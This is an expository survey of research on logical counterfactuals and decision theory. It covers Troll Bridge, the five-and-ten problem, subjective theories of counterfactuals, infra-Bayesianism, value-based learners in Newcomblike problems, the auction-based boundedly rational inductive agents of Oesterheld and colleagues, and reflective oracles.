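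In Garrabrant's variant of Newcomb's problem, an agent that habitually takes the 5 earns about 104 a round, while one that habitually takes the 10 earns 11. Suppose an agent keeps taking the 5 because it believes that taking the 10 would bring only 11, but its records from the 1% of rounds on which it explores show that taking the 10 brings 109. A bookmaker could use this disagreement between the agent's belief and its records to take at most 0.01 × 98 = 0.98 a round at a stake of one. If the agent trusted its records instead, it would switch to the 10 and lose more than 90 a round, so avoiding a Dutch book can lose an agent more than the bookmaker would have taken.

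The constraint also doesn't determine which of the two expectations is right. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent misled by Garrabrant's rich trader has a conditional expectation close to 0 for taking the 10. If its counterfactual expectation is also close to 0, the bookmaker can't exploit it, and the agent keeps taking the 5. If the agent is certain that it won't take the 10, the bookmaker can't exploit it whatever its counterfactual expectation is, correct or not.

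Demski conjectured that a farsighted agent in a world without traps would close the gaps between its counterfactual and conditional expectations by itself, because a lasting disagreement about an action makes the action worth trying. The agent would get evidence about the action only by taking it. An agent that fears a trap doesn't have this reason to try the action, so its two expectations could differ forever. Because of Troll Bridge, Demski didn't recommend dropping counterfactuals and using plain EDT. Demski went on to look for a theory in which an agent learns its counterfactual expectations while keeping them in line with its conditional ones.

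## 2019 to 2021: counterfactuals as subjective and learned

According to the Dutch-book argument, an agent's counterfactual expectations should equal its conditional ones. But Troll Bridge shows that an agent guided by conditional expectations can refuse to cross a safe bridge. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski tried to respect both results by proposing that the two expectations should agree in practice, but that the agent shouldn't calculate one from the other. The post sets out a research programme for which Demski hadn't worked out the mathematics.

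### Coherence instead of correctness

The idea came from Eisenstat, who presented Troll Bridge as an argument for CDT in the broad sense. An agent whose counterfactual expectations are separate from its proofs can expect crossing to go well. Demski resisted this for a long time because nobody could say which logical counterfactuals were correct, but eventually realised that Eisenstat's view didn't depend on the answer.

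On the subjective theory of counterfactuals, a wide range of beliefs about untaken actions can be rational, just as the axioms of probability allow a wide range of beliefs about tomorrow's weather. The axioms require only that someone who puts the chance of rain at 70% also puts the chance of no rain at 30%. A separate body of theory explains how evidence leads people who disagree toward agreement. Demski thought that the inventors of probability would have gone wrong if they had first tried to settle the right belief for every situation. Researchers still have to find the few constraints that rule out irrational beliefs about untaken actions, and show that an agent who obeys them learns what its actions do.

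The weakest version is the permissive theory. Write C(A|B) for "if B were true, A would be true". The theory has one basic axiom:

C(A|B) and B together imply A.

If an agent believes that taking the 10 would yield 10, and it takes the 10, then it must receive 10 or give up the belief. It can therefore test a counterfactual about any action by taking that action. The axiom doesn't constrain counterfactuals about actions the agent doesn't take. Further axioms are allowed as long as they leave two-boxing in Newcomb's problem rational.

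A permissive agent always takes the action with the highest counterfactual expectation. It has no chicken rule, because a counterfactual is a sentence with its own price, which stays defined even when the action has probability zero. It also has no forced exploration, and experiments only when it expects the information to make up for the utility lost by experimenting.

According to Demski, a proof that this agent learns would probably have to assume a world without traps, good enough feedback about utility, and no problems like Newcomb's. One result that seemed within reach concerns rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who predicts the agent's decision but not its random numbers. The agent can choose to play each move with probability one third, and a trader could bet that no option does better than this even mixture in the long run. If the trader makes money, the agent learns to play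 the mixture, and if the trader loses money, the opponent must be playing badly enough for the agent to do better than the mixture. This is only a sketch, and Demski noted that a proof would also have to rule out an opponent who misleads the agent early on to exploit it later.

Even the choice of axioms is delicate. Demski had hoped that the probability of the sentence C(A|B) would equal the probability that A would have if B were true. A similar principle for ordinary conditionals, known as Stalnaker's thesis, says that some notion of "if A then B" has a probability equal to P(B|A). But suppose the principle also holds after the agent learns whether B is true. Then

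P(B|A) = P(if A then B)

= P(if A then B | B) × P(B) + P(if A then B | not B) × P(not B)

= 1 × P(B) + 0 × P(not B) = P(B).

Learning A could then never change the probability of B, which is absurd. Demski conceded that the counterfactual version might fail too.

### Between the permissive and the inferential theories

The opposite view is the inferential theory, in which an agent evaluates an action by temporarily adding it to what it knows and seeing what follows. A Bayesian agent updates its probabilities on the action, as in EDT, and a proof-searching agent adds the action to its axioms, as modal UDT in effect does. The agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations are the same, so nobody can Dutch-book it over a gap between them. But once it has a proof that crossing the bridge implies −10, adding "I cross" gives −10, and the Troll Bridge argument succeeds.

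Demski rejected the permissive theory because of the Dutch book and the inferential theory because of Troll Bridge. The proposed compromise, the restrictive theory, keeps an agent's counterfactual expectations separate from its conditional ones but constrains them enough that they eventually converge to the conditional ones through learning, at least where feedback is good. The constraints must still allow the two kinds of expectation to differ inside a supposition.

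That freedom lets an agent cross in the Troll Bridge problem. Suppose the agent expects +10 from crossing and 0 from staying, both counterfactually and conditionally. The Troll Bridge proof starts from the assumption that the agent has proved that crossing implies −10. Under this assumption, its conditional expectation for crossing drops to −10, but its counterfactual expectation can stay at +10. The agent acts on the counterfactual expectation, so it crosses because it expects to gain. The troll only punishes crossing for a bad reason, so the agent gets +10. A proof of the bad outcome therefore no longer makes that outcome true, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply. Because the agent never finds such a proof, its conditional expectation also stays at +10, and the two expectations differ only under the assumption, which never holds.

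The troll could instead blow up the bridge whenever the two expectations differ. Demski answered that nobody could then cross safely, since followers of EDT don't cross anyway, and that not crossing would therefore no longer be a mistake.

A harder objection involves a troll that targets the system behind the counterfactuals. Demski replied that this system can be too weak to support the argument, but conceded that an agent might learn enough logic to become vulnerable again if the wrong traders started out with most of the money. The theory allows the agent to cross but doesn't require it to. The critic argued that if nobody can find the faulty step in the Troll Bridge argument, a mechanism that learns to reason well should learn to accept it. Demski suggested that the faulty step might be the one from "A and B can't both be true" to "A would have no chance of being true if B were". That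 step is sound in most ordinary cases, so the agent needs a way to learn when to make an exception.

### A false belief that experience doesn't correct

Demski tested whether experience could do this with a repeated version of Newcomb's problem, with a perfect predictor, $1 in the small box and either $10 or nothing in the big one. Let p be the market's probability that the agent will one-box. Two hypotheses compete:

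| Hypothesis | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Physical: the choice doesn't affect the big box | 10p | 1 + 10p |
| Logical: the prediction matches the choice | 10 | 1 |

Suppose the agent is permissive and traders who believe the physical hypothesis control most of the money. If the market predicts two-boxing with certainty, two-boxing is worth $1 under both hypotheses, so the round provides almost no evidence for one over the other. Rounds are informative when the value of an experiment makes the options about equally attractive, because the market then can't predict which one the agent will choose. At p = 0.5, one-boxing is worth $5 and two-boxing $6 under the physical hypothesis. The actual payoff will be $10 for one-boxing or $1 for two-boxing, as the logical hypothesis predicts.

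Traders who believe the logical hypothesis don't seem to get rich on such rounds, though they should. When the agent one-boxes and receives $10, the axiom forces the price of the one-boxing claim to 10. Traders who believe the physical hypothesis infer that the big box was full, so they move the price of the two-boxing claim to 11. The agent didn't two-box on that round, so nothing ever corrects this price.

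The arithmetic is easy to follow for a logical trader who buys a claim on the one-boxing payoff at $5 and sells a claim on the two-boxing payoff at $6:

| Bet | Agent one-boxes | Agent two-boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Bought one-boxing claim at $5 | Now priced at $10: +$5 | Now priced at $0: −$5 |
| Sold two-boxing claim at $6 | Now priced at $11: −$5 | Now priced at $1: +$5 |
| Total | $0 | $0 |

Trading more of one claim than the other amounts to a bet on which action the agent will take, and the market already prices that bet at p. As long as the physical believers set the closing prices, the logical trader earns nothing even if it is right about every payoff.

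Demski left open whether some cleverer strategy could profit. A commenter argued that the price of a claim that never settles could lie anywhere between the prices the two groups of traders would accept, so the logical traders might avoid the losing half of their bets. Demski replied that traders can sell only at the next day's price, which believers in the physical hypothesis control. But he said he had only tried and failed to show that this hypothesis loses, and had not proved that it survives.

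Eisenstat once defended the permissive agent's belief. An agent that one-boxes only as an experiment might think that the predictor rewards experiments but would leave the box empty if the agent one-boxed for the money, and its experiments could never refute this. Demski agreed that nobody can learn in such a world, but didn't think this justified a learning rule that protects the physical hypothesis everywhere. An agent should be able to learn what the notes in the five-and-ten problem are worth by trying them.

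### Bets that ignore proofs

Conditional bets would remove the false belief, because the market refunds any bet about the action the agent doesn't take. At the same prices, the logical trader gains $5 on one bet and gets a refund on the other, whichever action the agent takes. It profits every round until its bets determine the price.

Proofs affect ordinary conditional bets because traders build these bets from ordinary shares. Once the theorem prover proves that B implies A, shares of "B and not A" become worthless, and the conditional probability of "not A" given B falls to zero. A proof that crossing leads to an explosion would therefore make the agent certain of an explosion if it crossed, so the Troll Bridge problem would return.

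Demski suggested making the conditional bet a basic contract that nobody can split into parts. Like any bet on A given B, it is void if B is false, but a proof that B implies A doesn't settle it. A trader who trusts a proof that crossing implies an explosion can still buy the contract, but makes money only if the agent crosses and the bridge explodes. If the agent keeps crossing safely, that trader keeps losing, so the price reflects the record of crossings. Demski admitted that this "sounds like a huge hack", and none of Demski, Eisenstat and Garrabrant had a version that works within logical induction.

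The contract also departs from the usual definition of conditional probability as a ratio. Some philosophers, including Alan Hájek, reject the ratio as a definition because some conditional probabilities seem meaningful even when P(B) is zero. As far as Demski knew, they still accept the ratio whenever P(B) is positive, but the contract's price could differ from the ratio even in that case.

It probably needs the chicken rule too, since every contract on an action that the agent is certain not to take is void. So the method that lets experience correct the physical hypothesis also requires every action to stay possible, which the permissive theory did not. Demski argued that the rule would do less harm here than in the original Troll Bridge. In the original, a proof that crossing is bad implies that only the chicken rule could have made the agent cross. With the new contracts, the agent might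 also have crossed because the contracts favored it, so the explosion doesn't follow.

None of this is a theorem. Demski conjectured that a restrictive agent could learn without assuming that its world contains no Newcomb-like problems. It should also have less reason than a permissive agent to rewrite itself to use another decision theory. An earlier theorem by Eisenstat about agents that keep their own decision theory requires feedback on untaken actions, which an agent on its own never gets. Demski suggested that a human supervisor might supply some of this feedback by correcting the expectations that look most wrong. The proposal also doesn't cover counterfactual mugging and similar problems, where the agent would have to commit before learning certain facts. A later commenter described a theory under which an agent crosses the bridge, avoids the Dutch book and cooperates with its own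 copy, but the theory had no account of learning and its inventor hadn't fully formalised it.

### Different code or no fact at all

Jessica Taylor questioned whether an agent needs logical counterfactuals. In *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, a robot learns that its source code is A and then takes action X. Later it runs A on the same observations and finds that A returns X. To say that it could have taken Y, the robot seems to need a world in which A returns Y, but no such world is logically possible.

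Taylor's first alternative, counterfactual nonrealism, denies that there is any fact about what would have happened. Before acting, the robot doesn't know what it will do, so it can usefully reason about statements such as "if I take Y, then Q follows". Once it has taken a different action, all such statements about Y are vacuously true. Proof-based UDT already works like this. However, an observer who can predict the robot's action can't use these statements to judge whether it chose well, and spurious counterfactuals remain a danger. Taylor accepted that nonrealists probably need the chicken rule, and that Troll Bridge is then a problem for them.

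Under the second alternative, policy-dependent source code, a robot that took Y would have had different code, B. Its programmers would have written B, and the robot would have seen that its code was B. The robot can therefore consider taking Y without contradiction, even if it has proved that its actual code, A, returns X, so Taylor thought the chicken rule was unnecessary. The drawback is that what the robot sees early on depends on its whole policy, including what it does later.

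Demski doubted that such distant worlds would be a good guide to action. Suppose going left reliably gives a higher reward than going right. To evaluate going right, the agent has to imagine having different code, perhaps with an exception built in. Suppose the Nth version of this code goes right if at least N turns have passed and it has gone right on at most 1/N of them. If one in ten of the worlds that produce such code has very high rewards, then one of the first ten or so versions probably comes from a high-reward world. Say it is the tenth. Once the agent has gone left on more than 90% of turns, going right would mean that it was in that world. It therefore goes right until it has done so on more than 10% of turns, and never learns to go left consistently. Demski said that this argument was loose and that a fully developed theory might avoid the problem.

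Taylor replied that keeping the code fixed is stranger. If an agent built to maximise some quantity takes an obviously worse action, either that action was actually best, the agent was maximising something else, or it wasn't a maximiser. Logical counterfactuals assume that the action was best, which Taylor found the hardest of the three to believe. Demski found the approach more plausible after this reply, but still expected it to fail in the way described.

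A commenter suggested keeping the imagined world close to the real one by replacing A with a program identical to it except that it returns Y in this situation. Taylor considered this a form of policy-dependent source code, but had already warned that a troll could punish agents for special cases inserted into their code. Taylor also agreed with another commenter that the theory doesn't determine which program should replace A.

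Taylor later returned to nonrealism with a model of the five-and-ten problem in linear logic. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Linear Logic* (2006) explains, this logic treats formulas as resources, so a proof can't freely copy or discard them. Taylor gave the agent two rules:

Start → End and $5

Start → End and $10

Either rule uses up Start, so the agent can apply only one. A proof is a plan of action, and the agent looks for the proof that ends with the most money. Under two further rules, its program returns "five" if it took the 5 and "ten" if it took the 10. The agent can apply these only after acting, so it can't use them to predict what it will do. Within the logic there is only one outcome, but the rules for building proofs allow either plan.

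The model guards against spurious counterfactuals as the best-first proof searchers do. An agent that somehow knew beforehand that its program returns "five" would take the 10. A commenter asked what linear logic added, and Taylor answered that the model needs no infinite proof search and handles multi-step decisions more neatly. The work moved Taylor back towards nonrealism, and Taylor later said policy-dependent source code worked less well than it had first seemed.

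### Can anything outside the circle justify a counterfactual?

Chris Leong, in *The Nature of Counterfactuals*, asked why agents shouldn't believe absurd counterfactuals, for example that publishing a blog post would make the world explode. The natural answer, that an agent with such beliefs would do badly, is itself a counterfactual, and checking it requires deciding which worlds are possible. An agent will compare decision theories using the set of possible worlds it started with, and will usually conclude that its choice of worlds was best. Leong accepted this circularity, arguing that the alternative is to stop at a point with no justification, but admitted not knowing how to get from there to a concrete theory.

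In 2022, Leong's *Getting Unstuck on Counterfactuals* suggested working within the circularity by adjusting principles and judgements until they fit together. Its example was Stephen Casper's argument that someone using CDT to choose code for an agent in another world would pick code that follows functional decision theory, a relative of UDT. Leong thought it could be reasonable to trust a theory that recommends its own replacement, odd as that seems, because every argument has to start from some theory.

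The circularity allows at least one outside check: under the permissive axiom, observation can refute a counterfactual about any action the agent takes. The forum user tailcalled, who won a prize that Leong had offered for work on the circularity, found another in evolution. In *Some thoughts on "The Nature of Counterfactuals"*, tailcalled argues that people made up counterfactuals but not causality, and that evolution responds to real causality by trying out many organisms with slightly different DNA. This is an outside check, but it amounts to exploration by a population instead of by a single agent.

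Another participant in the discussion proposed defining counterfactuals through peers, meaning agents who get the same result whenever they take the same action. An agent learns about an action from peers who took it. If everyone who took one box in Newcomb's problem became rich and no one who took both did, an agent who counts those people as peers should take one box. The definition gives no answer when the agent has no peers or when none of them took the other action.

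### Kosoy's alternative

Vanessa Kosoy replied to Demski that an agent can learn to act well without a separate theory of counterfactuals. In Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest unspecified. The agent values each policy by the worst outcome that the hypothesis allows. Kosoy aims to prove that if one of the agent's hypotheses is true, the agent will in the long run earn at least as much as it can guarantee under that hypothesis.

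According to a comment on Taylor's post, the framework, then called quasi-Bayesianism, matches UDT on all Newcomb-like problems. Among the hypotheses that fit the evidence, the agent acts on the one under which it can guarantee itself the most utility. In the version of Newcomb's problem with $1 and $10, suppose one hypothesis is that the big box is always full. Two-boxing would then yield $11, so the agent tries it, receives $1 and rejects the hypothesis. A second hypothesis is that the contents are unknown and don't depend on the agent's policy. The big box could then be empty, so the agent can guarantee itself only $1. A third is that the predictor foresees the policy, in which case one-boxing yields $10. The agent one-boxes and gets $10. The belief that two-boxing would have paid $11 on that round may be impossible to refute, but it no longer affects the choice.

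Kosoy argued that the absence of traps is enough for this kind of learning. In the simplest case, the agent has finitely many hypotheses and its life divides into separate episodes. In each episode, it can follow the policy based on one hypothesis and record the reward. Kosoy's example of a suitable algorithm is Exp3, a bandit algorithm that would pick hypotheses at random and shift probability towards those whose policies have earned high rewards. The agent therefore still explores, but it tries whole policies instead of single actions.

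Kosoy also questioned the use of Dutch books, asking why an agent should care about bets that nobody in its world can offer. Demski accepted this as a weakness but thought such arguments had been good at identifying properties worth having. When asked, Demski had no example of an infra-Bayesian agent failing because it doesn't respect logic, and thought it plausible that such an agent would discard any hypothesis that did badly at Troll Bridge. Demski still objected that the agent would then cross without anyone learning where the argument against crossing goes wrong. Kosoy thought that, even for ordinary Bayesian agents, the algorithms with guarantees of this kind that could run in a reasonable time covered only very limited classes of hypotheses, such as worlds with few states.

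## 2021 to 2023: learning by testing promises

Reinforcement learners already learn to act without a theory of counterfactuals. A common kind, the value-based learner, estimates the reward from each action and updates those estimates as it learns. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally tries the others to keep its estimates accurate. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied what such learners end up doing when the environment responds to how they choose actions as well as to the actions themselves.

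### Where value-based learners settle

Their everyday example is a self-driving car that randomly drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others. Other drivers can't tell which kind of day it is. The records may well show that careful driving is better, because it prevents accidents and adds only a little time. But once everyone knows that these cars are always careful, people cut in front of them, and journeys take much longer than they did on the careful days of the experiment.

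In the standard model of reinforcement learning, the reward depends on the current state of the world and the action. Bell and colleagues let it also depend on the agent's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses its actions. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor reads the probability p that the agent will take one box, but can't foresee the draw itself. The average payoffs are

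one box: 10p

both boxes: 10p + 5

the policy as a whole: p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p.

The best policy is to take one box every time, which earns 10. But at every value of p, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one.

A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes is a best action for an agent that follows that policy. Bell and colleagues proved that a value-based learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy, assuming that it eventually takes its highest-valued actions almost always and that its estimates become accurate for every action. A learner therefore can't settle on one-boxing, since it would learn from its experiments that taking both boxes pays 15 instead of 10. It ends up taking both and earning 5, much like Garrabrant's exploring agent in a similar problem.

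Endless exploration rules out one-boxing, which is the better policy, but it also stops an agent from always taking a $5 note when a $10 note is available. If the learner tries some actions only finitely often, its estimates for them can stay wrong, and the theorem requires only that the actions it keeps taking are equally good. Always taking one box meets that condition because it involves only one action, and so does always taking the $5 note.

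Value-based learning can work even when others predict the agent. In one variant of Death in Damascus, death in Aleppo is less bad than death in Damascus, and the best policy, which is also ratifiable, is to flee to Aleppo two thirds of the time. In simulations, learners reliably found this policy if they shifted slowly enough from random choice towards the actions with the highest estimated value. An epsilon-exploring learner can't settle on it, because at any moment it strongly favors one city. In some other problems, even learners that shift slowly provably never settle on a policy.

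Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past*, showed that an agent that repeats whatever has worked in similar Newcomb-like problems ends up following EDT, which recommends one box. The learners of Bell and colleagues also repeat what has worked, but the results differ because of what the predictor knows. If it predicts each action with some fixed accuracy, the box is usually full on the rounds when the agent takes only that box, so the agent's records favor one-boxing. If it knows only the probabilities of the actions, the box is equally likely to be full whichever action the agent draws. Bell and colleagues consider the second case more realistic for AI systems, which can draw pseudorandom numbers even when others can read their code.

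An agent could avoid the problem by estimating the value of whole policies. Aryal, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small agent of this kind, based on Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism. In the version of Newcomb's problem with $1 and $10, it one-boxed whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, the point at which one-boxing becomes the best policy. But its designers gave it the full table of payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so the experiment shows that an agent can choose well once it knows what each policy would bring, but not how it could learn this.

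### A criterion that ignores untaken actions

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, proposed a theory of learning that never defines the reward an untaken action would have brought. An agent faces a series of decision problems, and in each one it picks an option from a finite list and receives a reward between 0 and 1.

Most theories of repeated choice do define the missing rewards, and use them to measure regret, the difference between what the agent earned and what it would have earned by following the best of some set of strategies. Minimizing regret can leave the agent worse off when others predict its choices. Suppose one option is worth 1/4 + p/2, where p is the probability that the agent takes it, and the other is always worth p/4 more. An agent that always takes the first option earns 0.75 a round but has a regret of 0.25, because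 the other option was worth 1. An agent that always takes the second option has no regret but earns only 0.25 a round, a third as much.

On each round t, the agent chooses an option and states an estimate e(t) of the reward r(t) it will receive. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option and promises a reward h(t) if the agent takes it. The agent considers a fixed class of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within a certain time limit.

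The agent must not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run:

limsup as T → ∞ of (1/T) × sum from t = 1 to T of [e(t) − r(t)] ≤ 0

An agent could meet this condition by always estimating 0, so the theory also limits how modest its estimates can be. A hypothesis outpromises the agent on any round where h(t) is greater than e(t). The agent then rejects the hypothesis, and if it keeps doing so it must have evidence that the promises are false. The evidence comes from a test set, a collection of rounds on which the agent did what the hypothesis recommended. The hypothesis's record is the total by which rewards exceeded promises on those rounds:

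record = sum over the test set of [r(t) − h(t)]

An agent covers a hypothesis if it rejects the hypothesis only finitely many times, or if the record, evaluated at the rounds when the agent rejects the hypothesis, falls without limit. A boundedly rational inductive agent is one that doesn't overestimate on average and covers every hypothesis in its class.

### The two banknotes again

In the five-and-ten problem, suppose taking the 5 gives a reward of 0.5 and taking the 10 gives 1. An agent has settled on the 5 and correctly estimates a reward of 0.5 each round. The hypothesis "take the 10, get 0.9" promises more than this estimate every time. The agent can keep rejecting the hypothesis only if the hypothesis's test record falls without limit, so the agent has to test it. But each test gives a reward of 1, which is 0.1 more than promised, and this raises the record by 0.1. The agent therefore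 can't reject the hypothesis forever, and the agent's estimate must eventually stay at 0.9 or above.

Because the agent must not overestimate, it must also earn at least 0.9 on average, so it has to take the 10 at least 80% of the time. A hypothesis that promises a higher reward closes the remaining gap.

| Hypothesis | Change in record per test | May the agent reject it forever? |
|---|---|---|
| Take the 10, get 0.9 | +0.1 | No |
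| Take the 10, get 1 | 0 | No |
| Take the 5, get 0.5 | 0 | No |
| Take the 5, get 1 | −0.5 | Yes |

The promise "take the 10, get 1" always holds, so the agent's estimate must rise to 1, and the share of rounds in which it takes the 10 must approach 100%.

Garrabrant's rich trader, which got refunds on its bets against the 10, has no equivalent here. A hypothesis can recommend the 10 with a promise of 0, but this doesn't affect another hypothesis that promises 0.9 for it. A hypothesis can keep the agent from testing the 10 only by promising more for the 5, and the agent will find out that such a promise is false. A spurious proof that the 10 is worthless is harmless for the same reason.

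### An auction of advice

Agents that meet this criterion exist. Oesterheld and colleagues construct one by auctioning control of each decision among the hypotheses, which they number 1, 2, 3 and so on:

```
on each round t:
    each hypothesis bids its promise, or its wealth if that is less
    do what the highest bidder recommends
    use the winning bid as the agent's estimate
    the winner pays its bid and receives the reward
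    hypothesis i receives an allowance of 1/(t × i²)
```

A hypothesis that overpromises loses money whenever it wins, until it can no longer afford high bids, while one that keeps its promises at least breaks even. The allowances give every hypothesis another chance after a run of bad luck. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit over time, but the amount per round shrinks towards zero.

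Both requirements follow from the accounts. Hypotheses can lose only what they have received, so the agent's total overestimate can't exceed the total of the allowances. That total is about 24 after a million rounds, which limits the average overestimate to about 0.000024. For coverage, suppose that on infinitely many rounds a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate. On those rounds, its account must have held too little to bid the full promise. Its total allowance grows without limit, so it must have lost an unlimited amount on rounds when the agent followed its advice.

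The auction takes little more time than running the hypotheses. A logical inductor is far slower because it has to find prices at which all its traders' orders balance, whereas the auction only has to find the highest bid. However, the agent can't belong to the class of programs it considers. If it did, another program in the class could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different one and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never test that hypothesis because it would never take the recommended action.

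The promises are needed because the agent might otherwise test its advisers under different conditions. Suppose the agent can choose a reward of 0.2 or 0.4 on odd days, and 0.6 or 0.9 on even days. One policy always takes the larger reward. Another takes the smallest reward above 0.5, or the largest available if none is that high. If the agent tests the better policy only on odd days and the worse one only on even days, it sees averages of 0.4 and 0.6 and prefers the worse one. With promises, the better policy promises 0.4 on odd days and 0.9 on even days. It delivers the promised reward every time the agent tests it, so the agent has no grounds for rejecting its promise of 0.9.

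### An option that pays only when the agent declines it

Oesterheld and Conitzer described a problem in which causal decision theorists buy boxes. The Simplified Adversarial Offer reduces it to a single choice between two options. The safe option pays 0.5. The risky option pays 1 if the agent's program, run on this problem, chooses the safe option, and 0 otherwise.

No deterministic agent could both know all logical truths and take the better option in this problem. If it knew it would choose the safe option, it would know that the risky one was worth 1 and choose that instead. If it knew it would choose the risky option, it would know that option was worth 0 and choose the safe one.

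A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take the safe option. The hypothesis "take the safe option, get 0.5" always delivers exactly the reward it promises, so the agent must eventually estimate at least 0.5 and earn that much on average. The risky option gives a reward of 0 whenever the agent takes it, so the agent can take it on only a vanishing share of rounds. The hypothesis "take the risky option, get 1" never stops promising more than the agent estimates, but its record falls by 1 with every test.

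On almost every round, the risky option would have paid this agent twice as much, so its regret stays at 0.5 a round. Regret-minimizing algorithms avoid this by choosing at random, which works only if the environment can't predict their random numbers. Oesterheld and colleagues accept that artificial agents can usually randomize in this way, but think a theory of rational choice shouldn't require it.

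### What these agents are guaranteed

The simplest theorem concerns secure payoffs. Suppose each round t has an option that pays at least L(t) whenever the agent takes it, and an efficient program can identify the option and calculate L(t). Then in the long run, the agent earns at least the average of L(t). So nobody can keep extracting money from an agent that could walk away, although the agent may lose some money while it learns.

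Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that their agents one-box in Newcomb's problem and make the choice EDT recommends in most problems of this kind. The Newcomb result requires the predictor to foresee the agent's tests as well as its usual choices. If it does, an agent that tests one-boxing finds the box full, so the promise of a high reward holds.

The same theorem implies that the agent will take both boxes against a weaker predictor. Suppose the predictor bases its prediction on f, the share of past rounds in which the agent took one box, and announces f before each choice. Taking one box yields 0.5f and taking both yields 0.5f + 0.25. Taking both then has a secure payoff that an efficient program can calculate, and the agent must earn at least that much on average, which it can do only by taking both boxes in nearly every round. As a result, f falls to zero and the agent earns 0.25 a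 round, when it could have earned 0.5 by always taking one box. The promises don't prevent this loss, because each one concerns the present choice and the loss comes from the effect of repeated choices on f. Bell and colleagues found the same failure in value-based learners.

Other theorems cover uncertain payoffs. If an option is a lottery with independent draws, and an efficient program can identify it and calculate its average payoff, the agent earns at least that average in the long run. The same holds for some payoffs that are fixed but too hard to predict. For example, suppose that on each round the agent can take a sure reward x or bet on a remote binary digit of π, receiving 1 if the digit is 1 and 0 if it is 0. The agent should learn to bet when x is below 0.5. A hypothesis that recommends the bet and promises 0.49 gains an average of 0.01 per test, so the agent can't reject it forever.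 The same is true for promises of 0.499 and others still closer to 0.5.

This argument fails if the agent tests the bet on unusually unlucky rounds. The theorem therefore assumes that no program with as much computing time as the agent can pick out rounds on which the digits average anything other than one half. Nobody has proved that the digits of π are this unpredictable, though they appear to be.

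None of these theorems establishes how long learning takes. In a 2023 interview on Daniel Filan's podcast, Oesterheld explained that the time depends on how soon the useful hypothesis receives enough money to win an auction, and on how much money goes to useless ones. Larger allowances let the useful hypothesis win an auction sooner, but they also lead to more bad decisions afterwards.

### Playing against each other

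When two of these agents play a game, each in the long run gets at least its maximin payoff, the most it can guarantee with a single fixed move whatever the other does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, that is 1, the payoff for mutual defection. Oesterheld and colleagues also proved a converse, which they call a folk theorem after similar results about repeated games. For any pattern of play that gives both players more than their maximin payoffs, some pair of boundedly rational inductive agents will converge to a pattern arbitrarily close to it. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2, which is more than 1, so such agents can learn to cooperate even though each cares only about the current round.

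The proof builds agents that cooperate on most rounds and reserve a small share for tests. When one player tests hypotheses that promise more than its usual estimate, the other makes the move that is worst for the tester. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 3 therefore yields only 1 at every test, because the opponent defects too. The agent can use this record to reject the hypothesis forever, although an unexpected defection on an ordinary round would have yielded 3. The criterion allows this because it doesn't require the agent to test a hypothesis under the conditions in which it rejects it.

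The theorem shows that cooperation is possible, but not that it is likely. Oesterheld told Filan that an agent playing against an exact copy of itself learns to cooperate, because the copies always make the same move and so neither ever gets the payoff promised for defecting alone. But if hypotheses can base their advice on something the two players don't share, such as the color of a pixel in each player's camera image, one player can defect while the other cooperates, and cooperation breaks down. In Oesterheld's experiments, which used fairly simple hypotheses, the agents generally learned to defect.

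### Is testing just exploration?

Testing needs no random numbers, and it is more selective than epsilon exploration. The agent has to test only hypotheses that keep promising more than it expects to get. An agent that reliably earns 0.8 never has to try an option again if no hypothesis in its class promises more than 0.5 for it, whereas an epsilon-exploring agent would keep trying that option forever.

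But the agent never stops testing, and the tests are still actions that its experience gives it reason to avoid. Suppose the second hypothesis on the auction's list promises 1 for taking the 5, while the best honest bid is 0.9. The hypothesis wins when its wealth passes 0.9, pays 0.9 and gets 0.5 back. It then has to collect another 0.4 from its allowance, which takes until the round number has grown about fivefold. If it wins on round 1,000, it will win again around round 5,000 and round 25,000. The average reward lost per round approaches zero, but there is no round after which the agent always takes the 10. Unless the agent already expects the highest possible reward, it also has to follow disastrous advice from time to time, such as advice to walk into a trap.

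A logical inductor can test a new trader with little risk by giving it a little money and seeing whether its predictions come true. Advice is harder to test. In Oesterheld's example, a friend says you should exercise more. You can check the friend's forecasts later even if you ignored them, but you won't find out whether the advice would have helped unless you follow it. This remains true when rationality is defined without counterfactuals, because a promise about an action can be tested only by taking the action.

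The theory also covers only immediate rewards. If a blue box gives a high reward now but ruins the next thousand rounds, the agent learns to take it. One could instead pay the winner of each auction a share of later rewards, but a hypothesis with a hundred-step plan would then bid less, because a reckless bidder might take over at step fifty.

Letting bidders own their plans creates other problems. Suppose an action pays 15 if a coin lands heads the next day and 5 if it lands tails. A sensible bidder would pay 10 for the right to the reward. If the rules force it to sell to anyone who offers slightly more than it paid, a rival can wait for the toss and buy only on heads. The first bidder then gets back about 10 on heads and 5 on tails, an average of 7.5, unless other buyers push the price up. It will have to bid less, so the agent may choose a worse action. If the rules never force a sale,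 a bidder that was rich early on can keep control of future decisions and shut out better plans.

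## 2018 to 2026: agents that predict their own actions

An agent that tests promises can't belong to the class of programs it considers, but other researchers have tried to build agents that do. These agents predict their own next action along with the other players' moves. Most of them follow EDT, so they still need a value for actions they predict they won't take.

### Reflective oracles

If a program can look up a prediction of its own output and then do the opposite, no definite prediction can be right. Fallenstein and colleagues introduced reflective oracles in 2015 to avoid this problem. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions of the form "is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than p?", where the program may itself consult the oracle. The oracle must answer correctly if the probability is above or below p, but may answer at random if the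 probability is exactly p.

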